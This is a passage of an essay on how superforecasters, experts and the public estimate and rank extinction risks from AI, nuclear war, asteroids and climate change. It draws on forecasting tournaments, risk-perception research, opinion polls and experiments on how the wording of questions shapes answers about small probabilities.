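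To get a single probability from the table, someone would also have to estimate how likely each world is. A person who thought them equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would get 6% by 2100. The panel's own answers about such scenarios need careful reading. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its account of an early question, in which panelists had predicted how the panel would later judge AI progress rather than how likely each scenario was. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that even the slow scenario assumes some disputed advances, such as progress in household robots, so people who expect less than that had no matching scenario.

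### Smaller disasters and faster timelines

Superforecasters were the least worried group about extinction in 2022, but they were the most worried about smaller disasters driven by AI. The institute asked how likely it was that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

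These forecasts are consistent, because an event that kills 50 people is 16 million times smaller than one that kills 800 million, and similar accidents happen all the time without AI. Forecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors in systems such as power grids. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, was as likely as not to come by 2035, which puts the overall chance by then at roughly one in three. People will be able to score this forecast, unlike a forecast of extinction.

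Superforecasters have also changed their minds about the speed of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026 they raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as experts did, while the public's forecasts hardly changed. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% success rate in 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert expected this in 2030 and the public in 2037.

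Even these forecasts may underestimate how fast AI is improving. All three groups expected the longest such task at the end of 2026 to take between three and four hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

Although superforecasters expected faster AI progress and more accidents, 70% of them thought in the same survey that AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

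## What surveys of the public show

Forecasters in the tournaments had to give numbers, but polls on the same subject usually ask the public to choose an answer such as "somewhat concerned" or pick a few worries from a list. Psychologists began studying what people mean by such answers in the 1970s, when the public's fear of nuclear power puzzled engineers who considered it safe.

### What people mean by risk

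In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared accident statistics with the benefits of various activities. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times greater than risks that others impose on them. Starr inferred this from the risks people already tolerated, but Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues thought it would be better to ask people directly. In 1978 they published a study in which 76 people in Eugene, Oregon, rated 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns.

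The participants judged how risky each hazard was and rated it on nine seven-point scales. These included whether people choose to face the risk, whether they can control it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. The scales overlapped a lot; for example, participants usually rated involuntary risks as hard to control. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces overlapping scales with a few underlying ones, and found that two factors accounted for most of the differences between the hazards' ratings.

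After further studies with up to 90 hazards, Slovic called these factors "dread risk" and "unknown risk". People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly, potentially catastrophic and unfair to those who bear them. Unknown hazards are new, hard to observe, slow to cause harm and poorly understood by scientists. Dread predicted people's attitudes better than unknown risk did. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they considered it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

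The same team compared three groups of lay people with 15 professional risk assessors. The professionals' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with estimated annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. Squared, these correlations mean that annual deaths accounted for about 85% of the variation in the professionals' ratings and 25% to 38% in the lay groups'. Two of the lay groups ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, while the professionals ranked it 20th.

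Lay people gave nuclear power the lowest death toll of all 30 hazards in an average year. But when the researchers asked about an especially disastrous year, many expected tens of thousands of deaths or more. So at least some of their fear was about a rare catastrophe, which an annual average does not show.

These studies have well-known weaknesses. The fifteen experts were a small sample, and they were generalists in risk assessment, so most lacked special knowledge of any one hazard. The two factors also describe average ratings much better than individual ones. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that they explained only around a fifth of the variation between individuals' ratings.

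### Placing the four hazards

Nuclear weapons were at the high end of the dread scale in Slovic's studies. They are more familiar, since most people know roughly what a nuclear explosion does. The other three hazards are harder to place, so their placement below is a judgement based on the definitions of the factors.

An asteroid impact would be catastrophic and hard to control, but it probably arouses less dread than nuclear war because nobody imposes it on others or profits from it. It is also familiar to people who have heard how the dinosaurs died out. Climate change is slow and hard to see directly, but decades of news coverage have made it familiar. It is unfair in Slovic's sense because the people who emit the most are often not the ones who suffer the most.

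AI should rank high on both factors, close to where nuclear power was in the 1970s. It is new, scientists don't fully understand it, and a few companies are building it without asking everyone else.

But people who often use AI tools worry more about AI than people who never do, which we might not expect if unfamiliarity caused the worry. In April 2023 YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons. Frequent users tend to be young, and young people worried more about AI, so age may explain part of this. Similarly, in a late 2024 survey described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 49% of respondents who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending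 the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents.

This makes it hard to dismiss the worry as fear of something strange, though it does not refute Slovic, whose factor concerns how well people in general understand a hazard.

### Values or mistakes?

Slovic wrote in 1987 that "there is wisdom as well as error in public attitudes and perceptions." He argued that experts define risk too narrowly when they count only deaths, and that the public also cares about whether people consented to a risk, whether they can control it, and who gets the benefits. Suppose a mountain kills ten climbers a year and a dam kills ten of the villagers living below it. The climbers chose to be on the mountain, while the villagers had no say about the dam and the company that owns it keeps the profits. A person can count the deaths correctly and still want the government to deal with the dam first.

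Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, took the opposite view in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He thought that public fears pushed Congress into rigid laws, and that regulators then spent vast sums on tiny risks. One of his examples was a lawsuit over a waste site in New Hampshire, a swamp where there were no children. It would have cost about $9.3 million to make the soil clean enough for children to eat small amounts of it on 245 days a year instead of 70. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced officials to compare risks across the whole government.

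The legal scholar Cass Sunstein agreed with much of this in *Risk and Reason* (2002). He accepted that fairness and consent matter, but thought they explain less of the gap than Slovic claimed. In his view, people often judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example of it, and when frightened, they think about the worst outcome and forget how unlikely it is.

How to interpret a public ranking of risks depends on the question people were asked. If they were asked which hazard is most likely, consent and fairness are irrelevant, so a strange ranking is some evidence of a mistake. If they were asked what the government should do first, those values are good reasons to depart from the order of expected deaths. The nuclear power results reflect both values and factual beliefs. People's dread of a disaster that a company imposes on its neighbours expresses a value, while the number of deaths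 they expect from it is a factual belief that could be wrong.

Sunstein and Breyer explain the public's high ranking of asteroids as a cause of extinction better than Slovic does. The charity 80,000 Hours similarly judges, in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, that people worry too much about extinction from asteroids and climate change. Slovic's theory better explains the public's views on regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans would make AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down, and that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People with very different estimates of the danger can agree that companies should not judge the safety of their own products.

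### Polls that compare hazards

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one of the first large surveys to include AI among other global risks. In June 2018 they asked 2,000 US adults how likely various hazards were within ten years. They defined a global risk as one that could significantly harm at least 10% of the world's people, a far lower threshold than killing 10% of them. Respondents thought harm from AI was less likely than harm from natural disasters or cyber attacks. When asked about machines that could do almost all economically useful work better than a typical person, 12% expected the result to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction.

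In 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adults how likely each of nine possible causes of human extinction was and, separately, how concerned they were about it. The two rankings differed. AI ranked fifth for concern, with 46% at least somewhat concerned, behind nuclear weapons and world war (both 66%), pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%). It ranked seventh for likelihood, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Asteroids and an "act of God" both ranked above AI for likelihood but below it for concern. Only 37% were concerned about asteroids, and 42% were concerned about an "act of God", though 62% thought it likely.

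Before any cause was mentioned, 43% of the poll's respondents said they were concerned about the end of the human race, but 66% then said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear war should also be concerned about extinction in general, so naming the cause probably made people more worried, or at least more willing to say so.

A more recent survey, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), polled 1,128 US adults in August of that year. Respondents could select up to three hazards as "the most likely to cause human extinction".

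| Cause | All | Democrats | Republicans | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 56% | 55% | 61% | 56% |
| Climate change | 34% | 56% | 12% | 49% | 26% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 35% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Asteroid | 22% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| AI | 16% | 12% | 18% | 21% | 11% |

The public ranked nuclear war first and AI fifth. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament ranked AI first, well ahead of nuclear war. They thought AI was about 90 times more likely to cause extinction by 2100 than asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes apart from disease.

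Some of that contrast arises because the survey question had no deadline. Over hundreds of millions of years a huge asteroid impact is close to certain, so a respondent thinking on that timescale could reasonably have picked asteroids even if a forecaster asked about 2100 could reasonably have ignored them. Also, 12% of respondents chose a religious apocalypse, which forecasters left out. Since 3% chose zombies, a few answers were probably jokes.

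Respondents could also choose only three hazards, so choosing one left fewer choices for the others. Over half of the Democrats chose climate change, which left them fewer choices for AI. Republicans chose AI slightly more often, but this doesn't show that they thought it was more dangerous than Democrats did. The answers also don't show how much respondents thought the hazards differed. Someone who gave AI a 5% chance and three other hazards a 6% chance would leave AI out, and so would someone who dismissed the risk from AI entirely.

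The public's ranking of risks can change when people estimate probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) cites a survey of 912 college graduates, run alongside the 2022 tournament, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. AI experts put it at 3%, and experts on other hazards at 2%. Mandel concludes that experts and the public agree that AI is the greatest of these risks. That conclusion is too strong, because college graduates are not the whole public and other hazards came out well ahead of AI in both of the YouGov polls. But the agreement on the number is striking, given how differently the public ranks AI when it picks from a list.

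### What the space agency should do first

Americans rank asteroids much higher when pollsters ask about NASA's priorities. In 2023 the Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 US adults to rate nine tasks for the agency. Monitoring asteroids that might hit the Earth came first, with 60% calling it a top priority, ahead of monitoring the climate at 50%. Only 12% gave top priority to sending astronauts back to the Moon, and 11% to sending them to Mars. In 2018 monitoring the climate had been just ahead of monitoring asteroids, by 63% to 62%.

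Pew asked about priorities for NASA, which can track asteroids but can do nothing about nuclear war. Work on AI safety was not an option, and respondents could call as many tasks as they liked a top priority. The answers therefore shouldn't be read as a ranking of hazards, but they fit the idea that priority depends on what money can achieve. An asteroid impact is unlikely, but finding asteroids is a clear job that NASA knows how to do and hardly anyone else is doing.

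### The polls of autumn 2026

Most of the polls in September 2026 covered only AI. They came soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a poll that Public First conducted for Politico. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC Center poll on the pace of AI and what the government should do.

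| Pollster | Sample of US adults | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | 2,064 online, 13–15 September, ±2.2 points | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | "Almost certain" 17%, "significant" 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | National poll, published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
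| AP-NORC | 2,140 online and by telephone, 24–28 September, ±2.9 points | Pace of AI development | "Too fast" 64%, "about right" 27%, "too slow" 8% |

Politico's respondents judged the size of a risk, and the first three answers add up to 63% who saw at least a moderate one. News outlets reported this as fear, as in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Someone can think a risk is moderate without being terrified, just as most drivers know they could die in a crash but aren't terrified of driving.

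In Quinnipiac's survey, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI "could potentially" cause human extinction. Even a small chance of extinction can worry people a great deal, and some respondents may have meant only that extinction would be bad. The 73% therefore do not necessarily think that AI is likely to kill anyone.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own; 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Many people who worry about AI's threat to human survival may be thinking of terrorists or governments, whereas much of the argument among AI researchers is about losing control of AI systems.

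The share of people who favor pausing AI development depends on the options a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48% said that AI was already good enough and that companies should pause development, while 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which 47% chose. Another 30% wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. Some people who want a slowdown would presumably choose a pause if the only other option were to continue.

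Smaller changes in wording seem to matter less. In 2023 YouGov asked about a six-month pause in three ways, and support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the case for a pause, and 60% with both sides. Its question about concern gave 46% in each of two polls, even though the questions before it were quite different.

Liberals and conservatives increasingly disagree about the risks of AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI "very serious". Many people probably take cues from politicians they trust, and President Trump has played down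 the danger. It is unlikely that liberals have simply received better evidence than conservatives since 2023. The split is still much smaller than the one on climate change, and Landymore notes that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain.

### Why worried people put other things first

Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't name it as a top issue, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of these, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents said extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of their two issues.

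That leaves about 2% of voters who did both, so the poll also shows how much the belief affected people's priorities:

Voters who thought extinction likely: 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7% put AI in their top two  
All other voters: 4 ÷ 73 ≈ 5% put AI in their top two

These shares are approximate because the published figures are rounded. But voters who expected AI to end humanity seem to have been hardly any more likely to treat AI as a leading issue.

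Voters can care about AI risk without naming it as a top issue. They could choose only two, and usually chose from prices, health care and jobs. A voter might expect AI to destroy humanity in her grandchildren's time but be unable to afford her insulin this month. If she thinks the next Congress could cut drug prices, but has no idea what it could do about AI, it makes sense for her to vote on health care.

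Voters may not see anyone to vote for on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on it, and those who chose a party split almost evenly between the two. An issue usually decides votes when people think one party would handle it better.

Jain's own explanation is that the danger remains theoretical until people see it affecting their lives. Jain compares this with abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* did not show how strongly voters would react. A 2026 YouGov survey fits this explanation. It found that 41% of Americans were concerned about some technology ending the human race, but more were concerned about its effects on misinformation (84%) and privacy (83%), which are problems people already have.

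Another possibility is that many people don't hold the belief very firmly. The subjectivists measured belief by what people would stake on it. Someone who thought AI would probably kill their children within 20 years would likely do something about it, or at least name it as an issue. Someone who answers "likely" to a pollster's question and never thinks about it again has staked nothing on the belief. I suspect this accounts for a good part of the 27%, though a poll cannot distinguish these voters from people like Carla.

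*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 80% of adults in an AP-NORC poll consider it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and about half did about promoting innovation. People could rate every goal as highly as they liked, and all the goals concerned the government's approach to AI. The ratings therefore show what people want from AI policy but not whether they would put AI policy ahead of hospitals, which is closer to what The Argument measured when it found 6%.

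### What "likely" can be compared with

In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Members of the public who answer a poll alone probably differ at least as much in the odds they attach to such phrases, since the analysts had agreed on the wording together.

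The share of people who call an event likely also differs from the probability they assign to it. Suppose the 27% of voters who say that AI is likely to cause extinction all mean a 60% chance, and everyone else means 1%. The average would be about 17%, but the median would be 1%, which is below the AI experts' 3%. Headlines that compare the share of people who say "likely" with an expert forecast can make the public look far more alarmed than it is.

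"Risk" is even harder to translate into a probability than "likely" because it covers both how probable an event is and how bad it would be. A superforecaster who gives extinction from AI a 0.38% chance could call that a significant risk, since it amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. An AI expert who gives it a 3% chance might choose the same answer to Politico's question, even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight.

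Verbal answers are more useful for comparing hazards within one poll, if respondents have the same options and the same deadline for each. They can also show change over time when the pollster repeats a question exactly, as with the rise in concern among liberals. But Quinnipiac's 73% and the 46% from 2023 do not show that concern rose by 27 points. Quinnipiac's question was easier to agree with because it asked about a threat to human survival rather than the end of the human race, and because it said "could potentially".

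Pollsters can avoid the vagueness of words by asking for a percentage, but the answer then depends heavily on the format of the question.

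## Experiments on how people judge small and unknown chances

Polls can show that two groups gave different answers, but they rarely show why. An experiment can show why if researchers randomly assign people to versions of a question that differ in only one way. Kestin and Soares had no randomly assigned comparison group at their Harvard talk, so some of the rise in the audience's estimates could have come from answering the same question twice. The best-known experiment on extinction forecasts has a similar weakness because the researchers changed several things at once.

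### The reference-odds experiment

The organisers of the 2022 tournament surveyed 912 college graduates, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The median respondent gave a 2% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. Both figures were between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger recalled wondering at first whether the tournament had taught him anything he couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

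The researchers then gave the same group a new version of the survey. It began with ten events whose probabilities are known, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

| Extinction by 2100 | First answer | Second answer | Size of the drop | Expected deaths, first and second answer |
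|---|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold | 160 million, 270 |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold | 400 million, 530 |

A government would treat extinction as an emergency if it believed the first answers, but could reasonably ignore it if it believed the second. AI's share of the overall risk changed little, though, from two-fifths in the first survey to half in the second. These are only medians for two questions, but they suggest that the new format changed people's estimates of the size of the risks much more than their comparisons between them.

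The two surveys differed in at least three ways. In the second, respondents gave odds instead of a percentage, saw examples, and had already answered once, which may have made them think their first answers were wrong. We can't tell how much each change contributed. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results suggested a way to find out. One group would see the rare examples written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would answer in odds but see only common examples, such as the 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident.

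### Correction or anchoring?

One interpretation is that the examples corrected a mistake. Karger thinks most people cannot tell 2% from 1 in 300,000, because they seldom have to think about events that rare. Someone who believes extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2% because those are the smallest whole percentages above zero.

To show how examples might help, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million, then changed the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. The example raised the estimate, so examples of rare events do not always lower people's answers.

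The other interpretation is anchoring, in which people's answers drift towards a number they have just seen. When Karger's team tested this by removing the lowest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that was left. They seem to have meant only that extinction was less likely than anything else on the list, so their answers depended largely on which examples it included. Karger was unsure whether they were badly calibrated or just trying to say that the risk was very low.

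The second set of answers is probably too low. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 15 million over the 78 years to 2100, and stays at that rate, humanity can expect to last more than a billion years, whereas a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. Humans are harder to wipe out than most mammals, but they have also built nuclear weapons. Toby Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets alone, about 1 in a million over a century, is higher than the respondents' figure for all causes combined.

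Both sets of answers could come from people who think extinction is unlikely but have no particular number in mind, so the first set is not necessarily right.

The format may also affect how large a chance seems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance. If so, a person answering in odds would have to give longer odds to express the same low level of worry. The paper also warns against comparing risks written as "1 in X" with different values of X, as respondents had to do with the ten examples.

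### Would experts shift too?

As of September 2024, Karger's team had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or domain experts. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had well-thought-out views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

A critic replied that a much smaller effect could still matter. If the new format lowered the AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by a factor of 100, it would fall from 3% to 0.03%. That drop would be tiny compared with the public's, but it would put the experts' estimate at less than a tenth of the superforecasters' in the tournament.

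Wording affects AI researchers' answers to other questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on a 2023 survey that gave different versions of some questions to random groups of AI researchers. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked the same about every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Despite the researchers' expertise, the framing shifted their answers by 69 years, though these questions were about dates rather than tiny probabilities.

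### Better ways to ask about small chances

People make two opposite mistakes with small probabilities, according to Morris. They usually ignore very unlikely events, but overestimate the chance of one when asked to think about it. Answering a survey about extinction requires people to think about such an event, so the survey may raise the estimates it is meant to measure.

Errors also arise because the probability scale stops at zero. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* explains that this is partly why estimates of very unlikely events tend to be too high. Suppose the true risk is 1% and ten people estimate it at 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10%. Their average is 2.5%, but their median is 1%. Forecasting studies therefore have a good reason to report medians, although a median doesn't help if most people make the same mistake.

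Raising an estimate of a rare event's chance can also be sensible. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) points out that relative errors grow as events get rarer. In 10,000 trials, an event with a 1% chance happens about 100 times, give or take 10, so a count is usually within 10% of the truth. An event with a 0.01% chance happens about once, give or take one, and may well not happen at all. A cautious person who has never seen it might reasonably assume that its chance is higher than its recorded frequency.

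Splitting a disaster into the ways it could happen can create new errors in judging how likely it is. Earlier experiments found that people think an outcome is less likely after learning the probability of each way it could happen. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed those experiments and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers produced much of the effect. They argue that some participants misunderstood the numbers. For example, if a bridge could fail in three separate ways, with chances of 4%, 3% and 2%, the total is about 9%, but someone who averaged the three would say 3%.

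Specialists can struggle with the format of a probability question even in their own field. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an effort to get cancer doctors' estimates for a computer model of treatment. When the doctors marked their answers on a line from 0 to 1, they seemed to space the marks in a visually pleasing way. The researchers then asked them to imagine 100 patients with particular characteristics, but the cancer was so rare that the doctors found this almost impossible. Bets also worked poorly, because some involved rare or unethical situations. The researchers eventually used a scale labelled with both words and numbers, which let the doctors give many estimates quickly.

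The institute planned to test methods for forecasting catastrophes on events with known answers. Morris describes asking forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, and testing them in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities. In 2024 Karger said that some ways of asking had produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, based on early results from a few hundred people in a study led by Pavel Atanasov. He was not sure the result would hold up.

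A method that works for lightning might not work for AI risks, because lightning deaths have a base rate. Karger suggests moving towards the harder questions in steps. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Past records would still be useful for that question, but technology might change the answer.

### How policymakers and scientists treat unknown odds

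People may also rank hazards differently because they dislike unknown odds. For *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti tested 80 policymakers from 49 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference, using an extended version of Ellsberg's urns. Each chose a colour and then an urn to bet on, or said they did not mind which. A correct bet was worth €50, though only one in every 50 participants played for real money.

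The known urn held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the policymakers compared it with three others:

- An urn that was either all red or all black, depending on the toss of a coin.
- An urn with unknown contents, about which two experts with excellent records disagreed. One was certain that every ball was red, and the other that every ball was black.
- An urn of 100 balls in an unknown mix.

The coin-toss urn offers the same 50% chance as the known urn, so it tests whether people can do the arithmetic. Someone who is indifferent between those two but avoids the urn with the unknown mix is probably not avoiding it because they miscalculated the odds.

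Policymakers were generally ambiguity averse, and Berger and Bosetti concluded that this was not necessarily due to an inability to calculate. Policymakers' countries and skill with numbers affected how they treated the coin-toss urn but not how they treated the unknown one. A separate experiment with 189 students gave similar results. *Ellsberg re-revisited* (Berger and Bosetti, 2016), an earlier working paper on both groups, reports that most participants treated the coin toss as an ordinary 50% chance but did not treat the experts' disagreement that way.

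The urn with two experts most resembles AI risk, where officials have to choose between confident specialists who contradict each other. But it does not show whether aversion would raise or lower a budget, since caution about the benefit and caution about the outcome can favour opposite choices. The bets also offered a small prize and no chance of loss, whereas officials spend other people's money and have to defend their decisions. Berger and Bosetti acknowledge that there is fairly little evidence on how well choices about urns predict behaviour elsewhere.

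In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013) got closer to real decisions by offering 29 climate scientists bets on their own subject. Each scientist first estimated climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. A scientist who gave a median of 3°C, for example, would then choose between a bet that paid $50 if a red ball came out of an urn that was half red and one that paid $50 if climate sensitivity was above 3°C. If 3°C really was her median, both bets had a 50% chance of winning by her own estimate, and she should have had no preference between them.

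When betting on ordinary urns, nine of the 29 scientists (31%) preferred known odds. Five (17%) made choices about climate sensitivity that did not fit any single probability. These five included three of the nine who preferred known odds, but only two of the other 20. If the two kinds of choice were unrelated, a link at least this strong would appear about 8% of the time, so the evidence for a link is weak. The evidence was stronger for bets on very high warming, which scientists understand least.

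Most of these scientists were therefore willing to bet on their stated probabilities, at least for a quantity their field has studied for decades. Millner and colleagues expect more ambiguity about less familiar climate variables. The same reasoning suggests that AI researchers would be less willing to bet on their estimates of extinction risk, although a winning bet on extinction could not be paid out.

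People sometimes prefer unknown odds. *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (2019) describes two experiments on investment returns in which most participants facing losses (59% in one and 65% in the other) preferred the ambiguous option. In a review of research on ambiguity, Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen found that people tend to seek ambiguity when a loss is likely but avoid it when a loss is unlikely. A catastrophe is an unlikely loss, so people are more likely to avoid ambiguity about it than to seek it, but experiments with urns that offer a 50% chance of a prize provide little evidence of this.

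Researchers also disagree about whether such choices reflect considered preferences. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) reports that just as many people made the usual choice in a setting where the standard theories of ambiguity aversion could not explain it, which suggests that some people were confused. But in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023), Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang explained the problem more clearly and participants' choices moved closer to those theories, so confusion does not seem to be the whole explanation.

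Ambiguity about the odds may matter less when people contribute to a shared goal. In *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022), Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues had 1,500 people in Spain play a game in which a group succeeded only if its members gave enough in total. In theory, people who plan for the worst should give more when the odds are unknown, but ambiguity did not change how much participants gave on average.

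### Why extinction does not seem uniquely bad

A hazard's priority also depends on how bad people think the outcome would be. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) studied this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all thought extinction was the worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% dying and extinction.

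If only the deaths of people alive today count, the first difference is four times as large as the second (6.4 billion deaths against 1.6 billion). Parfit thought the second was much greater, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question.

| Version | Share who thought the second difference was greater |
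|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% |
| Nobody dies, but 80% or all of humanity can no longer have children | 47% |
| A reminder that survivors would recover and humanity would have a long future | 50% |
| Survivors would go on to build a far better world | 77% |

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, we know that the reminder itself roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Many people seem to focus on the immediate deaths and not think about the long term unless someone mentions it. A poll with only the first version might therefore have led someone to conclude that the public cares little about future generations. Even after the reminder, half did not give Parfit's answer, so some of the disagreement is probably about values.

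This may help explain why the public and existential risk researchers have different priorities. In the same study, a large majority of 71 people committed to reducing existential risk found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. People with this view have more reason to treat AI and nuclear war differently, since the tournament's forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to leave no survivors. Someone who sees little difference between extinction and a catastrophe with survivors would give more weight to whichever catastrophe seemed more likely.

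### Insensitivity to the number of lives

People often respond weakly to differences in scale. In a study by William Desvousges and colleagues, published in the early 1990s, separate groups said how much they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Each person saw only one number, so they may have been reacting to the idea of a bird covered in oil rather than to the number of birds.

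David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1997) found a similar pattern with human lives. They asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. This is about $1,100 per life in the first case and $100 in the second, although a life saved is worth the same in both.

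If people react in much the same way to a million deaths and a billion, they will rank hazards mainly by how likely or vivid they seem, which would push rare but enormous disasters down the list. However, these answers may not tell us much about public budgets. A household can't pay 100 times as much for 100 times as many birds, but a government can move large sums between programmes. Officials also usually see several options side by side, which makes differences in scale easier to notice.

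### Does worry about extinction crowd out other harms?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and misinformation. In a poll, people who worry about one AI risk might worry about the others because they dislike AI, which could hide any distracting effect. An experiment avoids this problem because researchers choose at random who reads about extinction.

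Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested how news headlines affect people's concerns about AI in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only convenient results. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not make them less concerned about immediate ones. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

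Finding no distraction in samples this large is informative, because the experiment would probably have detected anything more than a slight drop in concern. If two groups have 1,000 people each, for example, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.09 standard deviations, or around a tenth of a point on a typical five-point scale.

This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about years of news coverage, since participants saw a few headlines and answered soon afterwards. They could also rate every harm as very worrying, because they didn't have to give up concern about one harm to express it about another.

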